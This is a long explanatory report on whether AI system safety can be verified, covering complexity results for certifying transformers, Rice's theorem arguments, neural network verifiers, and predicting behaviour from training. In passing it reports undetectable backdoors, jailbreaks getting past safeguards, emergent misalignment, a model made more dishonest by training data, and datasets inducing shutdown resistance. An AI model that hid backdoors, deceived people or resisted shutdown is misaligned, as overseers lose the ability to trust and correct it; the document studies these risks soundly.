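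They also identified a type of transformer that is easy to check. Its earlier layers combine only nearby tokens, and only its last layer averages over the whole text. That average is a fraction A/B, where A and B are sums with one term per position and B is positive. If the model leaks when A/B is above 0.3, then it leaks exactly when A − 0.3B is above 0. Since A − 0.3B is also a sum with one term per position, a program can find the prompt that makes it largest by working from left to right, storing only the last few tokens.

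With a vocabulary of two tokens and terms that each depend on ten neighbouring tokens, the program tracks 2⁹ = 512 combinations at a time. It can cover all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens without running the model on each one. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, terms that depend on just three tokens would require 10¹⁰ combinations. The method also fails if the last layer takes two averages, because the two fractions have different denominators. Certification is then coNP-complete again, as it is for a two-layer transformer in which each layer takes one average over the whole text.

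### Worst cases

These hardness results are all about the worst case. They imply that no fast algorithm is right about every network in a class. Where a result shows only NP- or coNP-hardness, this assumes that P and NP differ. An algorithm might still be fast for most networks, or for all the networks that training produces. The networks in the proofs are artificial. In one of Feng and Stiller's proofs, the model reveals its secret exactly when the prompt gives a solution to a 3-SAT formula.

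However, somebody could deliberately build a model like that. Feng and Stiller mention work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a classifier's behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect the backdoor with a feasible amount of computation. A worst-case result is therefore more worrying if we do not trust whoever trained the model.

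These results apply to any method of reaching a correct verdict, so they do not favour simulation over static analysis. If we could quickly write down a short list of test prompts that was certain to expose any leak, we could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by running the model on that list. The results therefore do not support the fifth step of the argument from cellular automata, that the only way to verify behaviour is to run the system.

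### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Knowing that a problem is NP-complete is not enough to determine how long its hardest cases take. Trying every assignment for a formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and researchers have long known somewhat faster methods. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Many researchers have used ETH to derive precise lower bounds for other problems.

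In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false, and both companies released versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n and that also counts the solutions. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later. They developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT.

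Extensions of two of the results above relied on ETH. Froese and colleagues used it to show that checking a network region by region is essentially the best possible method. Feng and Stiller used it to show that certifying one type of transformer takes time exponential in the number of neighbouring tokens that its local layer combines. The refutation of ETH removes the support for both bounds but does not show that they are false. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the consequences of ETH in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

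Part of the argument for the first bound also still holds. Froese and colleagues translated the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to each other into a question about a network whose number of inputs grows in proportion to k. A much faster way to check networks with few inputs would therefore give a much faster way to find such groups of points. ETH was the reason to think no such method exists.

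The completeness results do not depend on ETH, because translations like the one from 3-SAT to a ReLU network work however long 3-SAT takes to solve. The new algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time, so they do not affect the question of whether P and NP differ. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's algorithm brings no improvement for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

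Researchers who want precise lower bounds can try other hypotheses, such as one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows algorithms as fast as the new ones and excludes only those that reduce the running time's exponent to the formula's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as the square root of the length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that this hypothesis remains plausible.

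The refutation also has no practical effect on the formulas that people want to solve. For a formula with n variables, the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × log log n / √(log n). Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, this equals n at 65,536 variables and is still three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables. The constants make the algorithm much less practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the faster version just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a formula.

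### How neural network verifiers work

Practical verifiers try to prove that a property holds for a whole region of inputs at once. For example, a verifier might try to prove that a network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest technique is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. Here both units range from 0 to 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that the two units can't both be large at once.

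We can then split the problem into cases, which is the idea of branch and bound:

1. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
2. If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.

This proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If one of the cases had still been undecided, we would have split it again. For a ReLU network, the splitting ends at the latest when every unit is fixed as on or off, because the remaining calculation is then linear. But m undecided units can require up to 2ᵐ cases, so splitting does not remove the worst-case hardness.

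Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. We can bound each unit by a straight line that it never exceeds, instead of by a fixed range. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because x cancels out, which proves the property without any splitting. Verifiers combine bounds of this kind with branch and bound, which splits the cases that the bounds leave unresolved.

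Bound propagation alone is a sound checker, meaning that it never approves a network that lacks the property, but it may fail to approve one that has it. It takes only about as much computation as a few forward passes. But in a deep network, small overestimates can build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove the property.

Real networks can be much easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which could in principle be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex still proved several properties for every input in the relevant regions. One was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no conflict" stays on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

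Since then, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property. A tool has a limited time to prove the property or find an input that violates it. A typical task for an image classifier is to prove that no small change to the pixels of a particular picture can change the label. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, verification has made substantial practical progress for feed-forward networks, while transformers "remain largely out of reach".

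A model with 100 billion weights is more than seven million times as big as the collision-avoidance networks, which had about 13,000 weights each. Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these operations poorly. A language model also runs its network again for every token it generates, and each token affects all the later passes.

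The properties to be proved are also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. A small change to a picture and a change of label are both easy to define with numbers. A language model's developer might want to prove that the model never helps anyone to build a weapon, in any conversation. Those conversations do not all lie close to one known example, and no simple formula defines the forbidden outputs. Feng and Stiller's test for leaks can include paraphrases, translations and coded versions of a secret, but only if an efficient program can recognise them. Even a complete proof would not cover a leak that the program missed.

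## Does Rice's theorem rule out verifying that an AI system is safe?

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying that a particular AI system is safe, although several writers on AI safety have concluded that it does. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Developers can verify particular systems without an algorithm that is right about every program.

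Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not what its code looks like. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the number 7, but an algorithm can easily check whether a program's code has more than 100 lines.

### A proof from the halting problem

Take the property "never deletes the file", and suppose that some checker could decide it for every program. For any program M and input w, we could then write this program:

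```
1  run M on w inside a sandbox
2  delete the file
```

The sandbox prevents M itself from touching the file, so the program deletes the file exactly when M halts and the program reaches line 2. We could therefore use the checker's verdict to determine whether M halts on w. Since we can write such a program for every M and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The same method works for any other property of a program's visible behaviour. If a silent program, one that runs forever without doing anything visible, has the property, we pick a program q that lacks it. Otherwise we pick a q that has it. We then change line 2 to "behave like q". The new program behaves like q if M halts and like the silent program if M doesn't, so deciding whether it has the property means deciding whether M halts.

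We can confirm that a program is unsafe in this sense by running it until it deletes the file, but no search can confirm every safe program. For some requirements, neither answer is semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, and uses two programs to show this:

- On request number n, program A runs M for n steps. If M has halted by then, A loops forever; otherwise it answers. A answers every request exactly when M never halts.
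- Program B ignores the request, runs M to the end and then answers. B fails to answer exactly when M never halts.

No search can confirm every program that meets the requirement, or every program that violates it, because the first search could be run on A, and the second on B, to confirm that M never halts.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a program like the two lines above to argue that no algorithm can contain a superintelligent machine. The journal version of their article appeared in 2021. They make three assumptions:

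1. A superintelligent machine is a program that takes the state of the world as its input and can act on the world.
2. The program can simulate any Turing machine, and the state of the world can include any input for such a machine.
3. The program's language has an instruction that harms humans and takes a finite time to carry out.

Their theorem covers all programs and all inputs, and their Turing machines have infinite tapes. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on a very strict definition of a control strategy, which must stop the machine whenever it would harm humans and let it run in every other case. A strategy that blocked every harmful run and a few harmless ones would keep everyone safe but would not meet this definition.

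They also write that any solution must simulate the program, because the check must not itself harm anybody. This doesn't follow. If the harmful instruction is the only way to do harm, a program that doesn't contain it and can't rewrite itself is harmless, and we can see this from the code without running it.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from Rice's theorem. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept its output on every input. The models in this proof are arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. Since developers can choose what they build, Melo and colleagues propose building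 models that always halt.

Feed-forward networks already meet this condition, and their inputs have a fixed length, so a program could in principle try every input. Language models need a limit on the number of tokens, and an agent that calls a model in a loop also needs a limit on the number of calls.

Melo and colleagues write that once we can decide whether a system halts, we can decide its other properties too. This is true only if the inputs also have a maximum length, as they do in the feed-forward network example. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program M for n steps, deletes the file if M has halted by then, and stops. It halts on every input, but it is safe only if M never halts. Similarly, a transformer's forward pass always ends, but no algorithm can decide for every two-layer transformer whether it accepts at least one input.

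Their other proposal is to run the judge on every output instead of checking the model. If the judge rejects an output, the software returns a substitute that the judge accepts. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the weights are. For example, if a network should output a probability, a final step can replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and a system that always returned the substitute would also satisfy it.

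### Finite machines and self-modification

In reply to Melo and colleagues, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* grants that safety is decidable for any one finite system, but argues that a guarantee for a general AI would have to cover every finite hardware configuration. The proof uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. For any Turing machine, we can write a logical statement that describes a completed run on a finite grid of times and tape positions. The statement is true on some finite grid exactly when the machine halts. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can tell for every such statement whether it is false on all finite grids.

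The argument assumes memory that is finite in each case but has no upper limit. Developers who know what hardware their system will run on can set a limit, and then the theorem doesn't apply. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires.

The paper also considers systems that rewrite their own code. It proves that for some rewriting methods, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. It therefore concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

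This conclusion is too strong, because we can prove some properties of programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program prints a number and then rewrites itself to print a number one higher next time. If it changes nothing else and has no instruction for deleting files, we can prove that it will never delete one, even though its behaviour keeps changing. The theorem covers all programs under a method of rewriting, but a developer can restrict which rewrites a system may make.

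### Programs that consult their checker

Pérez-Acle's main theorem is about an AI that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. Under its rulebook, the gatekeeper approves a program only if there is finite, machine-checkable evidence that the program is safe. The AI may submit any program, with no limit on the program's running time or memory. Since no search can confirm every safe program and only those, no rulebook lets the gatekeeper approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

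For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it misses. This program has access to the rulebook and to its own code:

```
1  search for evidence on which the rulebook would approve this program
2  if there is any, delete the file
```

If the rulebook approved this program, the program would find the evidence and delete the file. The rulebook would then have approved an unsafe program, so it can't approve this one. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

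If the gatekeeper only has to decide whether a program will delete the file within T steps, it can run the program for T steps. But a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program would, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction comes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, it will be wrong.

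This result comes closer than Rice's theorem to supporting the claim that the only way to verify a system is to run it. But it applies only to a gatekeeper that must reach the right verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle notes that static analysis can be faster if it sometimes gives no verdict. The result also compares the check with only a single run. If a program must be safe on a huge number of inputs, one proof that covers them all can take much less work than running the program on each.

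To find out how often programs happen to be hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Running the programs for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps missed none of the unsafe programs he identified. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker. These random programs are tiny, so the figures don't show how often AI-written programs would be hard to check.

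### Proofs about one program

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, has since illustrated this. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, halts, and leaves more symbols on the tape than any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver.

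When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but hadn't been proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof that none of them halts and verified it with the proof checker Coq. These particular machines could be settled even though halting is undecidable for machines in general.

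Proving that even one short program is safe can be very hard. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

### Checkers that sometimes give no answer

Sound checkers exist for ordinary programs as well as for neural networks. One way to build them is abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It follows a program through its steps using ranges of values instead of particular values, as interval bound propagation does. Here is a five-line program to check:

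```
1  n = a positive whole number typed by the user
2  x = 2
3  while n is not 1:
4      x = 10 - x;  n = n/2 if n is even, otherwise 3n + 1
5  if x > 9: delete the file
```

Nobody has proved that this loop ends for every n, because line 4 applies the "3x + 1" procedure. The checker can still prove that the program never deletes the file:

1. Before the loop, x is 2.
2. After one pass, x is 8. The smallest range that contains both values is 2 to 8.
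3. If x is anywhere between 2 and 8, then 10 − x is also between 2 and 8. Further passes therefore can't take x outside this range.
4. When the program reaches line 5, x is at most 8, so it doesn't delete the file.

If a range keeps growing from pass to pass, the checker replaces the growing end with infinity, which ensures that the analysis finishes.

Now suppose line 5 deletes the file if x is 5. The program is still safe, because x is only ever 2 or 8. But 5 lies between 2 and 8, so the checker can't approve the program. A better checker could also track whether x is odd or even. Since 10 minus an even number is even, x can never be 5, and this checker would approve it.

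Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker will fail to approve some safe programs, however much we improve it. When the checker examines the two-line program from the proof, it can't rule out that line 2 will run, so it doesn't approve the program. If M never halts, the checker has failed to approve a safe program, but this error doesn't cause anyone to lose files.

Such checkers are already in use. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which admits a small extension program only if it can prove the program safe. How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on the checker and the programs. When he examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, sound methods classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe and made no mistakes. A cruder rule approves a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. In a separate test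 on small finite models, that rule approved 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five.

In proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof of its safety, so the checker only has to verify the steps, not find the proof itself. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

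The proof checker is a small program that people can verify, and it can be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof. This weakens another argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that anything capable of supervising a general AI must itself be a general AI and therefore just as hard to verify.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

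In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this approach to existing software. The AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Proofs of this kind had previously taken experts years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on many automatically generated inputs to find any that make it fail. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size would make the tested programs fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000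 lines, or 33 per instruction.

Fuzzing is a form of simulation, and the proofs are static analysis. While constructing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. For this kind of software, static analysis revealed behaviour that running the programs had not.

The guarantees cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tested them all. But the proofs don't cover larger inputs, other ways of calling the libraries, or hardware that behaves differently from the model.

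They also cover only certain failures, such as crashes and memory errors. A library could satisfy the specification and still return wrong results. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to write, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed formal verification because it worked only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. The restriction on programs looks less serious than it did in 2016, because the 123 libraries are ordinary software that was already in use, but the restriction on inputs remains.

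### Weights without a specification

Trained networks may be much harder to prove things about than software libraries. A programmer usually has a reason to expect a loop to work, and a proof can express that reason as a condition that holds on every pass, like the range from 2 to 8 in the example. Training adjusts weights only to lower the loss, so nothing ensures that the weights will have a structure that allows a short proof.

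Developers can instead prove properties of the code around the network, such as the permissions that keep an agent from deleting a file. Melo and colleagues' judge works similarly, but it has to recognise unacceptable outputs, which is harder than recognising an attempt to delete a file. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identified settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

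The paper's first, non-computational objection to verified alignment is that we have to specify what a system should be aligned with to verify that it is aligned. People disagree about this, and it is hard to find out what they want or what an action will lead to. Their values also change over time, partly because AI systems influence them.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. This may be harmless today, but the same help could become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding mechanism. Nobody writing a specification today can name that pathogen, because it doesn't exist yet.

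The paper's second claim is that even with a fixed target, nobody can generally guarantee alignment in open-ended use. This claim relies partly on worst-case theorems, but the paper argues that the worst case matters because a general guarantee must hold in rare situations too. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. The third claim is that individually aligned systems can still cause harm when they interact with one another and with human institutions. The paper concludes that society needs continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions as well as alignment research.

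The paper also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to obtain quantitative guarantees by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper objects that these guarantees depend on the specification and on a sufficiently accurate model of the world, and that such a model is hard to obtain in an open and changing environment. The libraries' proofs also depend on a model, but a processor is much easier to model than a society.

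Even if the halting problem were decidable and a program could decide any property we wrote down, we would still have to specify what "safe" means. Rice's theorem therefore adds little to the argument about specification.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao writes that we use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that training could make a system safe only if the examples covered all those rules. This argument might rule out a proof that a system always behaves well, but not a proof that an agent never deletes a certain file, because we can state that rule without listing any others.

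The lack of a formal definition of "dangerous" is a reason to run a system as well as analyse it. A proof about all of the system's outputs requires such a definition, but a tester can often recognise a dangerous output without one. However, the tester can judge only the outputs that the system produces during the test.

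## Can behaviour be predicted from the training data and procedure?

According to the argument from cellular automata, nobody can predict a system's behaviour from its training specification either. Training resembles an automaton in that the weights are the configuration and the optimiser repeatedly updates them by a fixed rule. In gradient descent, the standard method, each update shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example. Unlike updates in Rule 110, which depend only on the cells, these updates also depend on the data. But if training repeats the same examples in the same order, each full pass acts as a fixed rule that turns the weights at its start into the weights at its end.

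### Training examples as logic gates

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, proved that such passes can carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory. "Online" means that training updates the weights after every example. Their main case is a support vector machine, a simple classifier with one weight for each number in its input. In the basic version of the proof, every example has the label +1, and each training step multiplies the numbers in the example by their weights and adds up the products. If the total is below 1, the step adds the example to the weights. If it is above 1, the weights stay the same.

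A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a value not yet set. A NOT gate consists of two training examples. The first has a 4 in the position of the weight being flipped, the second has a −2 there, and both have 0 everywhere else.

- If the weight is −1, the first total is −4, which is below 1, so the weight becomes 3. The second total is −6, so the weight becomes 1.
- If the weight is 1, the first total is 4, so nothing changes. The second total is −2, so the weight becomes −1.

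A NAND gate outputs false only if both its inputs are true, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. Here the gate uses three weights, two for the inputs and one for the output:

| Training example | Both true | One true, one false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| −2, −2, −2 | −1, −1, −3 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
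| reset both inputs | 0, 0, −3 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the third row, the total is −2 if both inputs are true and 2 or 6 otherwise, so an update occurs only when both are true. Resetting an input takes two examples. The first has −2 in the input's position, which turns a 1 into −1 and leaves a −1 unchanged. The second has 1 in that position, which brings the input to 0. The gate erases its inputs, so the construction copies them first.

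With these gates, one pass through the data can evaluate a whole circuit, copy its outputs back to its inputs and clear the gates for the next pass. An extra weight stays at 0 unless the circuit outputs a chosen target, which sets it to 1. Deciding whether a circuit that runs on its own output ever reaches a given target is PSPACE-complete. Determining whether the extra weight ever becomes positive is therefore PSPACE-hard, just as it is hard to determine whether an automaton on a finite grid ever produces a given cell state. Chatziafratis and colleagues proved the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

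The proof requires someone to choose all the examples and their order, and to repeat the sequence without shuffling it. Developers don't normally choose data to build a circuit. The hardness also depends on asking whether the circuit ever reaches its target, which may take exponentially many passes. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, running the training gives the answer. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the construction works for only one pass, and predicting the exact result is then P-complete, like predicting Rule 110.

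Some kinds of training have a shortcut. If the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, as in ordinary least squares, every update is a linear transformation plus a constant shift. We can combine a whole pass through the data into one matrix and square it repeatedly. About 20 squarings cover a million passes, although we have to round the numbers to keep them manageable. The same kind of doubling works for additive automata such as Rule 102.

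Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, showed that for any halting Turing machine that computes a network's weights, one can handcraft a larger network in which gradient descent follows the machine's steps and arrives at the same weights. The theorem shows what gradient descent can be made to do in a network designed for the purpose, and most networks are very different from Welper's.

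### One weight or the overall loss

In the training runs used in the PSPACE proof, we can predict roughly where the run will end up and how low its loss will be, even though predicting the sign of one weight is PSPACE-hard. Standard guarantees for gradient descent imply that the support vector machine's weights come close to the best solution for its data. As Chatziafratis and colleagues write, "Viewed from afar, OGD [online gradient descent] is nearly converging." Coarse-graining a cellular automaton can likewise make its large-scale behaviour predictable even when the states of individual cells are hard to predict.

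Predicting some AI behaviour is like predicting the loss, because it involves an average over many outputs. Examples are a model's accuracy on a thousand test questions and the share of harmful requests it refuses. Predicting the answer to one particular prompt is more like predicting the single weight. It isn't clear which kind of question "will this model be honest?" is, because honesty sounds like an average but might depend on a small part of the training data. We can't answer this from the theorems, so we have to look at what happens in real training.

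### Forecasts from smaller runs

Developers forecast the loss of a large model with scaling laws. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate it. These forecasts can be very accurate. The developers of the Delphi series of language models published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less computation than the training run. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five models of particle-physics data, trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit, and the largest error was 0.66%.

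Such forecasts can also fail, and their error bars may be too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals meant to contain the true loss 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time at larger scales. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws based on small models unreliable, but reports that these laws hold even for models with a few million weights if researchers tune the training carefully.

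Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss, because small models often get nearly every question wrong and their scores show no trend. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its computation underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) got within 3 points using the same small models. They made the problems easier by varying amounts, for instance by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt, so that even the small models solved some. The most accurate Delphi forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token.

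Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore modelled accuracy as a single S-shaped function of β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of the model's size or computation, H is the amount of help and the βs are constants. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original problems. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers tested the method only on existing models, so they have not shown that it works for models that haven't been trained yet.

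Another approach gives a neural network the losses on individual tokens instead of only their average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a mean error of 2.04% on 66 tasks, 38% lower than with the usual formula. Developers can often estimate a capability before the full training run, although nobody can prove such a forecast from the data. Wolfram therefore overstates the case when he claims that nobody can tell from the training examples whether a system will be able to do a particular thing.

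### The same data with a different seed

The random seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. It carries no information about the task, so we can change the seed and train again to see how much of a model's behaviour the data alone determine.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Training mostly went the same way every time, though there were a few outliers. The differences are clearer in individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one older language model with five seeds on each of several tasks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the five versions averaged 85% and differed by only a fraction of a point, yet any two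 of them disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, where they averaged 68%, two versions disagreed on 21%.

Safety behaviour shows a similar split. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models. They found that how often safeguards failed depended most on the training data, while which prompts they failed on depended mainly on the individual pretraining run. The pattern of failures across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same run and 0.811 between models from runs with different seeds.

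Average scores also depend on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful models became after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Every model became more harmful, which was predictable, but in the most extreme case the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores on a 1,000-question benchmark varied about twice as much between seeds as the usual margin of error for a test of that size. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for human-like cognitive biases. Some almost disappeared with one seed and were strong with another, although averages over three seeds were fairly stable.

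Larger models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each next token. The models' predictions diverged early in training, and only the larger models later became more alike again. Seed studies require many training runs, so most use small models and may exaggerate the seed's effect on the largest systems.

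This variation isn't evidence of undecidability, because every training run is a finite computation. Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice with the same seed, data, code and hardware. The runs differed only because graphics processors don't always do a calculation in exactly the same way. Yet the prompts that got past the two models' safeguards matched barely better than those for models with different seeds. Repeating a training run therefore may not reveal how the original model behaves. Nobody knows how to work out a seed's effect without training the model, so a forecast based on the data alone can at best give probabilities for individual answers.

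### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data and that isn't just a loss of ability. Other teams have since produced it with bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data.

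It is hard to predict whether training a model on a task will make it misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was more severe in larger models. Most models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, all four models became misaligned when trained on each of three datasets, which included bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Earlier training had made one of these models less prone to misalignment, but it became misaligned too.

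In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model with some trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, can pass it on to another model through training data that do not mention it. This effect, called subliminal learning, can occur even when the data are sequences of numbers, and a person could not detect the preference by reading them, however carefully.

Developers have also encountered side effects by accident. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. The company left it out when training the next version.

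In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for more examples. They picked eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, and found 6,575 datasets that cause one of these behaviours in a small language model. Each dataset has about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The effects of 72% of the datasets also appeared in five other models. Among the datasets whose effects AI judges found hardest to predict, the figure was 53%.

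The collection shows that people who look for such datasets can find them easily, but it doesn't show that they are common in ordinary training. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model.

### Predicting side effects before training

Ye and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Because most datasets cause several of the behaviours, a random guess would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6, an AI model, was right 86% of the time.

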